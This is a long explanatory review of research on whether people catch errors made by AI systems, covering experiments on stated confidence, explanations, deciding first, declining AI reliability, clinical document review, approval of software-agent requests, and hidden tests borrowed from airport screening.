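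Participants may learn to ignore a confidence figure that is often wrong. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on this, in which people see only the AI's confidence, guess whether its answer was right, and immediately find out. Investigators who want to measure first reactions should therefore withhold feedback and show each participant few confident errors. They can still collect enough errors by giving different ones to different groups.

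### How much stated confidence matters

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) varied the correctness and stated certainty of AI verdicts in a fact-checking experiment. Each of 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a certainty score. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. Participants used 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones. They used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones.

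Those averages show that people responded to both correctness and certainty, but they don't show how people treated wrong verdicts given with high certainty. At least three patterns fit the published figures.

| Verdicts used | Right, high certainty | Right, low certainty | Wrong, high certainty | Wrong, low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty matters equally for right and wrong verdicts | 81% | 65% | 44% | 28% |
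| Certainty matters only for wrong verdicts | 73% | 73% | 52% | 20% |
| Certainty matters only for right verdicts | 90% | 57% | 36% | 36% |

High certainty would have led people to accept 32 more wrong verdicts in every hundred in the second pattern, but would have done no harm in the third. The experiment also had only two claims for each combination, and each claim kept the certainty score the model had given it, so differences between the claims could explain a difference between high and low certainty. The low scores were an unusually strong warning. One verdict of "false" came with 31% certainty, which many people would take to mean that the claim was probably true.

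Medical studies also leave unclear how an AI's stated confidence affects whether reviewers catch its errors. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues in which 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The stated confidence was between 65% and 94%. The published result on how confidence interacts with expertise and type of explanation covers only the cases where the advice was right. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so each physician saw only about two wrong answers, too few to show much about how confidence affected their response to errors.

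In an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, ten readers used language models on 100 chest imaging cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that readers were much more likely to use the advice well when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82). But the investigators don't seem to have assigned confidence at random. If the models were confident mainly when they were right, readers could have got this result by accepting all high-confidence advice.

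An AI can also convey confidence through its wording. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes how to vary this by using hedges such as "might" and "possibly" in some answers and definitive statements in others, while varying the amount of detail separately. This matters because people may find a long answer convincing even if it is no more confident than a short one.

Hedges can be very effective when they are attached to the statements that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly those AI statements known to be wrong, and acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. No real system could do this, since it would have to identify its own mistakes. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 29 fell on wrong statements and 13 on right ones. The hedges lowered correctness ratings by 23 points on a 100-point scale for the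 right statements, but by only 10 for the wrong ones. The raters seem to have responded to the hedge rather than the error, so a confident mistake would have received no extra scrutiny.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The quality of its explanation mattered more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of people's initial confidence in their own answer lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If people at one level of confidence switched half the time, those one point higher would switch about 37% of the time.

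*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence the AI states. An overconfident AI could therefore make reviewers more confident in a wrong final answer, and an organisation that uses a second reviewer only when the first is unsure would miss the error.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both may be based on the same shadow on an image.

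Like Schemmer and colleagues' participants, dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* rarely changed their first answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up 82 of 569 right answers after wrong advice (14%) and corrected 139 of 1,384 wrong ones after right advice (10%).

### Explanations as a remedy

Evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers why an AI reached its answer helps them notice bad reasoning. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Both groups detected 90.4% of disease. If that figure is sensitivity, the whole gain came from specificity,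 which was about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations may have helped radiologists dismiss the AI's false alarms, or made them more willing to believe the AI when it correctly found nothing. Only results split by whether the AI was right could distinguish these two possibilities.

The chest X-ray experiment described by RSNA splits its results between physicians who saw a box around the suspicious area and those who saw a similar image from a previous case.

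| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes made physicians more accurate when the AI's advice was right, and there was no evidence that they changed accuracy when it was wrong. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. In an earlier study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, so marking part of an image does not always have the same effect.

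Higher-quality AI reasoning made readers in Jiyoung Song's study less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but also more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71), according to AuntMinnie. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise an acceptance rate from 40% to 53%. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a tumour in the chest wall but described its appearance on the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

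The format can also matter. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues tested several formats with radiologists and reported that step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. A list of possible diagnoses, though familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that readers can look for the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, which they can't do with a list.

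Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that the format of an AI's explanations made no significant difference to clinicians' accuracy. The 22 clinicians diagnosed lung conditions with four explanation formats and two levels of AI reliability, in an order that varied between participants. Their average accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They made only about 31 mistakes in 880 decisions, too few to compare the four formats. Of those formats, they trusted highlighted text most.

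Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence was 3.66 before participants saw the AI's answer, 3.61 after it and 3.81 after the explanation, but the explanation did not improve accuracy. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

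The most convincing account of these mixed results is that they depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A quotation that settles a factual question meets that condition, but a fluent argument about an ambiguous scan usually doesn't, because the reader has to examine the scan again to test it.

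Reviewers may read an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two documents that the AI had used as evidence. Among those without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in their use of wrong verdicts, so reading less evidence did no measurable harm in this case. But the explanations discussed the evidence directly, and a reviewer who relied on a misleading summary without opening the documents would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

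### Deciding first

Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think about the case. It is meant to get reviewers to examine the evidence first and then treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

In the best-known early study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that forcing significantly reduced over-reliance in that study, but that people tended to dislike the designs that reduced it most. If an organisation adopted such a design, its staff might type in a token first answer just to see the AI's.

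Later results were less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who might be expected to need the help most. Deciding first also seems to have made little difference to how often the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study followed wrong advice.

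Experiments in which reviewers decide before seeing the AI's output also need a control group that takes a second look without AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. The paper acknowledges that it had no such control group, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

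### An AI for heart sounds that gets worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested having people decide before they saw an AI's recommendation. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that they became steadily less accurate during the experiment.

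| Block of ten sounds | AI reliability | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and answered again. Everyone saw a visual display of the sound and could replay the recording as often as they liked. In the last block, the investigators paired sounds with displays from different recordings, as a further clue that something was wrong.

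Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. The AI was wrong on every sound in the last block, so accuracy in that block is also the catch rate. It was 52% for the group that decided first and 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The trial gives good reason to doubt that deciding first protects reviewers, but only weak evidence that it harms them. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 27 points for the 13-point difference, which is compatible with a benefit of at most about one point from deciding first in this block. The interval applies only to the ten sounds tested and would be wider for heart sounds in general.

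The fall from 81% to 58% is not evidence that participants became less careful. Suppose that in every block they were right on 84% of the sounds the AI got right and 58% of those it got wrong. Their accuracy would still fall from 81% in the first block (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 58) to 58% in the last. Showing whether they became more vigilant would require a separate catch rate for each block, and the first block had only one error to catch.

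The participants who decided first judged every sound without help, under the same conditions as their final answer, so their first answers provide an unaided baseline. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, accuracy with the AI was below this baseline, so the AI was making participants less accurate than they would have been alone. For example, if their first answers in the last block were right 75% of the time, a final accuracy of 52% would mean that they changed at least 23 right answers to wrong ones for every hundred sounds.

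This baseline also helps with two weaknesses of the design. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later results. Stable first answers make a large effect on skill less likely, though a trial of 24 people could have missed a modest one. The mismatch between sound and picture could also have confused participants in the last block, but it was present for both their first and second answers, so it cannot by itself explain why people changed a right first answer after seeing the AI's.

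Even with the baseline, the mismatch could have affected the two groups differently, because only one group gave first answers. The mismatch may also have alerted some participants to the malfunction. If so, they would have caught fewer errors from an AI that failed without such a clue. No participant listened a second time without a recommendation. A better design would vary the order of the blocks for some participants and include a block with 0% reliability and matching pictures.

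Participants seem to have doubted themselves more readily than the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell over the blocks, although those answers stayed about as accurate. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Doubting themselves more readily was partly reasonable, given what Schlicker and colleagues had told them. If an AI is 96% accurate, a physician is 80% accurate, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements.

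But the number of disagreements should have raised suspicion. Under the same assumptions, the physician and the AI would disagree on about two sounds in ten if the AI were still 96% accurate, and on eight if it were always wrong. A 96% accurate AI would produce eight or more disagreements in ten only about once in 5,500 attempts. The participants who decided first had all the information they needed to make this comparison, yet only three of the 24 mentioned a decline without prompting, the same number as in the other group (12.5% overall). When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

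### Feedback that contradicts the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on physicians, with 223 participants in total. Each physician decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Unlike the heart-sound participants, who never learned the right answers, the physicians saw after each decision whether the patient recovered.

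In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
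| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The two kinds of patient differed only in the label, so the gap in the physicians' ratings measures the label's effect without a separate unaided group. It was about 20 points on the effectiveness scale in both experiments. The physicians also wrongly believed that a useless drug worked, but the AI does not seem to be the main cause, because they rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 out of 100 even for patients the AI had labelled less sensitive. Earlier research had found that people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

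In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive, so fewer of those patients recovered. The treatment rates imply about 19 recoveries among the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 14 among the other 30. To detect this effect, a physician had to compare the two label groups separately among treated and untreated patients. Only about three patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated, so there was little to compare.

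That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients recovered in each group regardless of treatment. The physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for patients with the favourable label. Reviewers who get outcome feedback may therefore still miss an AI's mistakes, especially when they act on its advice and rarely see what would have happened otherwise.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI's labels may have been sensible in such an artificial task. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable, and doctors generally have good reason to follow established classifications. The experiments also did not include labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they would show a gap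 even if physicians had stopped following the labels halfway through. The ratings at the end are better evidence that the physicians had not learned enough.

### Testing whether people notice a malfunction

Each of these manipulations can expose a different failure, provided the study includes the right comparison.

| What investigators vary | Failure it can expose | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
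| Stated confidence | Accepting an error because the AI seems sure | The same wrong answers with high, low and no confidence |
| Explanation | Accepting an error because the reasons are persuasive | The same wrong answers with and without the explanation |
| Timing of the advice | Giving up a right answer | First and final answers, with a second look without AI |
| Outcome feedback | Not learning that the AI is wrong | Beliefs about identical cases with different AI labels |
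| Reliability over time | Not noticing that the AI has got worse | A group whose AI stays reliable |

Most studies keep the AI's reliability constant, so they don't test whether reviewers notice when it starts to malfunction. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of an AI's errors. When the AI is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, both miss five. Then a faulty update makes it wrong on 50 of 100. The first reviewer still catches half the errors and misses 25. The second notices the change after 20 cases, having missed about five errors, and stops using the AI. A study with a constant 10% error rate would give both reviewers the same score. Chu and colleagues varied reliability between blocks but shuffled their order. This is good for comparing levels of reliability, but it doesn't simulate an AI that works well for a long time and then fails.

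In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos over three rounds. In the last round, a deceptive assistant replaced the normal one for some participants without warning, while the others kept the normal one. Accuracy with the deceptive assistant fell to around 20% on questions that people answered without watching the relevant part of the video, yet their confidence in their answers hardly changed. This shows how much an unnoticed failure can reduce accuracy, but the 20% figure covers only answers that people chose not to check. Some of those who watched the relevant part may have caught the errors.

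The heart-sound trial had no group whose AI stayed reliable, so it couldn't measure false alarms, where people report a decline that didn't happen. When asked, 37.5% of participants reported a decline, but this figure is hard to interpret because the question may have suggested the answer. If 25% of people with a steady AI would also have reported a decline, only about 12 or 13 points of the 37.5% would reflect real detection.

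In a direct test, investigators would let the AI work normally until participants came to rely on it, then make it fail at a random point for half of them. All participants would have a button for reporting a suspected malfunction. Investigators would mainly measure what share of participants pressed it after the failure, how many errors got through before they did, and how often participants pressed it when nothing was wrong. They should also test a gradual decline and a failure confined to one kind of case, because a sudden failure on every case is probably the easiest malfunction to notice.

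## Tests of review in live work

Most people in the experiments so far knew they were in a study. A hospital that already uses AI to draft documents can study ordinary work instead, because its computers can store each AI draft and the version the clinician signed.

### Comparing the draft, the signed version and the source

The comparison also needs a source, such as the patient's chart or a recording of the visit. Assessors check every claim in the AI's draft against the source and list any important facts the draft left out. They should do this before they see the signed version, because the clinician's edits would draw their attention to the errors the clinician caught. Then they check the signed version for each error and omission.

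| AI draft | Signed version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim | Corrected or removed | Caught error |
| Wrong claim | Still there | Missed error |
| Important fact missing | Added | Caught omission |
| Important fact missing | Still missing | Missed omission |
| Correct and important claim | Made wrong or removed | False rejection |

Counting the edits with software takes much less work but, as with AI-drafted replies to patients, the count doesn't measure the errors that remain.

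*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows that how much physicians edit a draft can be only loosely related to its errors. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34%, yet they reported no quality concerns in the 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed about 8%, although some of the drafts they rated had serious faults.

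Many edits have nothing to do with accuracy. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they cut wordy passages and replaced colloquial language so that a note would not read like a transcript. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians changed names and doses but also turned long paragraphs into lists.

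A low edit rate is just as ambiguous. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that physicians edited 31.5% of AI-written summaries and 44.8% of physician-written ones, and presented the lower rate as a sign that the AI summaries were better. They may have been, but physicians would also edit less if the AI's errors were harder to notice.

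### The paediatric discharge trial

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, that tracked errors from draft to final record. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive either conventional documents that staff assembled from templates or documents that a language model drafted for a clinician to review. They analysed 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts (83%), which might suggest careful review.

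| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught | Catch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the chart | 22 | 18 | 82% (61–93%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% (13–48%) |

The clinicians missed 20 of these 44 errors. I calculated the intervals from the counts, treating the errors as independent. The intervals would be wider if a few clinicians or documents accounted for many of the errors. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of error is large.

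One likely reason is that an invented statement about a child often conflicts with what the clinician remembers from the examination, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can read naturally. "OM", for example, can mean an ear infection (otitis media) or a bone infection (osteomyelitis). The 82% may also include unsupported statements that clinicians cut only to save space, whereas they are less likely to correct an abbreviation by accident.

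No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, so the true rate among AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also covered only one hospital, and its analysis left out nearly a quarter of the randomised children.

A larger study could measure the catch rates more precisely. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes research on 1,294 real hospital stays, half of them with AI-drafted summaries. If wrong abbreviations were as common there as in the paediatric trial, the drafts would contain about 245 of them. The margin of error in the catch rate for these errors would shrink from roughly 19 percentage points to 6, but assessors would have to check about 650 drafts against hospital records.

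### Whether review improves the draft

Another approach is to grade whole documents from three groups: documents written without AI, AI drafts that a clinician has reviewed, and the same drafts before review. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians in South Korea wrote notes on 50 cases with and without AI. The notes they wrote with AI scored higher than those they wrote alone, but lower for completeness than the unedited AI drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 out of 5, according to JUCM. The study could detect this difference only because it also graded the unedited drafts. The physicians may have sensibly cut unimportant details, or they may have removed something a patient needed.

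*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial in Kyoto, used the same three groups. Reviewing a draft discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch, but the trial had only 17 physicians, and the uncertainty interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more.

Review can remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record* reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often turns a misheard word into nonsense, but a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence. The same clinicians might therefore do much worse with AI-written notes.

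Some researchers have looked for deference to the AI without identifying its errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients in two Chinese hospitals. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and the specialist received its report, which included a preliminary diagnosis. The researchers then tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish specialists' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance, which they consider compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the AI's conclusions.

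The test is not sensitive enough to support that conclusion. Suppose the chatbot's diagnosis is wrong for 5% of patients and specialists copy half of those mistakes. Only 2.5% of notes would contain a copied error, and each would look like an ordinary note about some other illness. Specialists could also copy every correct diagnosis without changing the notes, if they would have reached the same diagnoses alone. A more direct test would find the patients the chatbot misdiagnosed and check what the specialists wrote about them.

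### Reviewers who do not know who wrote the draft

Clinicians may treat a draft differently if they know it came from an AI, and blinding removes this influence. In the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, cardiologists finalised draft reports on echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) without knowing who had written them. Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* lists an AI, a sonographer (the specialist who takes the scans) and another cardiologist as the sources of the drafts. The scans were old, so the reports did not affect the patients' care.

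In *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports that cardiologists substantially changed 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones. A change to any one of 15 measurements counted as substantial. If cardiologists changed each measurement independently and with equal probability, they would need to change only about 4.5% of measurements for half the drafts to count as substantially changed.

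Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human drafts, so a general trust or distrust of AI cannot explain why they changed both at similar rates. The similar rates do not show that the drafts were equally accurate, though, because the cardiologists decided what to change after reading each draft and may have missed more errors in one kind than in the other.

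An earlier trial of a single measurement, how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, shows why this matters. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI more effective than sonographer interpretation of cardiac function on echocardiograms* reports that cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The article describes the AI as about 10 percent more accurate. But if the AI and the sonographers had each been wrong on 30% of scans, and cardiologists had changed only wrong assessments, they would have caught 56% of the AI's errors and 91% of the sonographers'.

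Investigators should also check that the blinding worked. Fierce Biotech's *ESC 2022* (2022) reports that cardiologists in the earlier trial guessed the source correctly in about a third of cases, guessed wrongly in about a quarter, and were too unsure to guess in 43%. When they did guess, they were right slightly more than half the time.

A blinded trial can measure catch rates if it has a reference standard. Syfrah lists agreement with a consensus of cardiologists among the outcomes for AI ECHO INSIGHT. Kaiser Permanente describes this as a consensus of the finalised reports, so the drafts could have influenced it. A panel that had seen none of the drafts would provide a better standard.

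Blinding also removes the deference that comes from knowing an AI wrote the draft, and a hospital may want to measure that deference. Investigators could do so by giving two groups the same wrong draft and telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a sonographer did. If the first group caught 30% of errors and the second caught 45%, the label alone would account for the difference of 15 percentage points.

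### Approving and interrupting software agents

Claude Code, a software agent that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human help, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

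That may well be true, but a 97% approval rate does not prove it. Like the override rate, the approval rate does not show whether users refused the right requests. If fewer than 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. Anthropic notes that most requests are probably safe and routine.

To find out how often users catch harmful requests, investigators need to know which requests were harmful. They could have experts examine a random sample, but harmful requests may be too rare for this to work well. Suppose users approve 9,700 of 10,000 requests, and experts examine a random 500 of the approved requests and find one that is harmful. The best estimate is that users approved about 19 harmful requests, but the 95% interval runs from about one to more than 100.

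Interruptions are also difficult to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

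They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, as Anthropic suggests. But users may also interrupt because they have thought of a better idea, not because they have caught an error. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, or may give the agent harder work. Following the same people over time, on similar tasks with known errors, would help separate these explanations.

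Both rates leave out much of what supervisors do. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. A developer who blocks access to a customer database before starting will have fewer dangerous requests to refuse, so good supervision can raise the approval rate. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so other developers may supervise agents differently.

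Reviewing AI output week after week can also be discouraging. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors spent three months checking conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. An improved interface helped with the repetition but not with the uncertainty. A one-hour test could not have revealed these problems, but the study did not measure catch rates, so it is unclear whether the tutors became less careful.

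### Hidden tests in airport screening

Airports have long been able to test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and gives screeners immediate feedback.

1. Experts X-ray guns, knives and imitation bombs and store the images in a library.
2. The software occasionally inserts one of these images into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.
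3. The screener clears the bag or marks it as suspicious.
4. The software records a catch or a miss and tells the screener that the threat was artificial.
5. It removes the artificial threat so that the screener can examine the real bag.

The catch rate here is the share of artificial threats that screeners report, with the software's record of each insertion as the reference standard. The false rejection rate comes from the real bags that screeners stop but turn out to be harmless.

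Researchers have used the results to evaluate training and working conditions. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter found in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners* (2007) that training improved screeners' detection of projected threats, including items they had not seen in training. Meuter and Lacherez found in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016) that detection at an airport declined in longer sessions when bags arrived quickly.

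Scoring individual screeners reliably takes a lot of data. If a screener catches 24 of 30 projected threats, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so a drop to 70% the next month does not necessarily mean the screener has become worse.

A good score on projected images also measures only one part of security. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. They were trying to defeat the whole checkpoint, including body scans and searches, so their results are not comparable with those scores.

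An organisation could test reviewers of AI output in much the same way, by occasionally putting a known error into a correct draft. It would face several of the same problems as airports.

Reviewers may be able to tell that an error was planted. A gun image inserted into a baggage X-ray might overlap a laptop in a physically impossible way, or the same image might appear so often that screeners remember it. If every planted error in medical notes were a wrong dose, reviewers would soon learn to check doses. Investigators can ask reviewers to guess which errors were planted and check whether they do better than chance. They should also compare catch rates for planted errors with those for real errors that a later audit finds.

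Reviewers may also game the test. They could warn one another about a known test case, though a large and changing set of errors makes this harder. They could also reject far more than they should if only misses count against them, so it helps to score false rejections too. Gaming is more likely when reviewers can lose their jobs over a single poor result.

The hardest problem is withdrawing the planted error in time. Airport software can remove a projected image of a gun within seconds, but a clinician might read a false dose in a draft and tell the patient before signing anything. A safe system would have to hold back the altered document, restore the correct version automatically, and keep other staff from seeing the error. Even then, the most dangerous errors may be unsuitable for live tests. Investigators can plant serious bugs more safely by giving developers a copy of the code that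 cannot reach customers.

Hidden tests can also change what they measure. If an AI errs in 1% of documents and investigators plant errors in another 1%, reviewers encounter twice as many errors as before.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures of objects for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

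Some of these misses may have been slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that it persisted in harder searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags. Baggage screening and the review of AI output are more like the harder searches.

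In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used a kind of hidden test to see whether radiologists miss more breast cancers when cancer is rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms as a single set, in which half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

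A hospital that relied on the second figure would expect to miss 12 of every 100 such cancers but would miss 30. Rarity may not explain all of the difference, because the six radiologists also knew they were in a test, and test conditions can improve or worsen performance.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, attribute the rise in misses when targets are rare to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, not to a loss of ability to recognise it. Suppose radiologists have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2) in a test and in the clinic, but catch 88% of cancers in the test and 70% in the clinic. Their false alarm rates would be about 20% in the test and 7% in the clinic. A test set with many cancers would then overstate both how many cancers they catch in the clinic and how many healthy women they recall.

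This also explains why some studies find no effect of prevalence. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in the AUC. The AUC would stay the same if readers only became less willing to report what they saw.

These experiments did not involve AI advice, but the same problem probably affects assisted review. A reviewer who has checked 200 correct outputs in a row has learned that looking rarely turns up an error, and so has less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in every third output.

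Investigators often measure how well people find errors only at a high error rate. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists 100 reports, half of which contained planted errors. Two groups of trainees found 52% and 53% of the errors, and more senior radiologists found 69% to 94%. The language model then checked 800 routine reports and found 117 real errors, but the radiologists did not take an equivalent test. Their scores may therefore overstate the share of errors they would find in routine reports.

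A direct test would put the same 20 AI errors into two sets of outputs. One group of reviewers would see them among 20 correct outputs and the other among 980. The second group would have to review 1,000 outputs, which is one reason to spread the test over months of ordinary reviewing.

### Estimating unseen errors from two reviews

When a full reference standard is too expensive, two independent reviews of the same material can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count the marked animals in the next catch.

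Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors in a set of AI-written documents and reviewer B finds 24, with 18 in common. A found 18 of B's 24 errors, or 75%. If A also found 75% of all the errors, there must be 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them. More generally:

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

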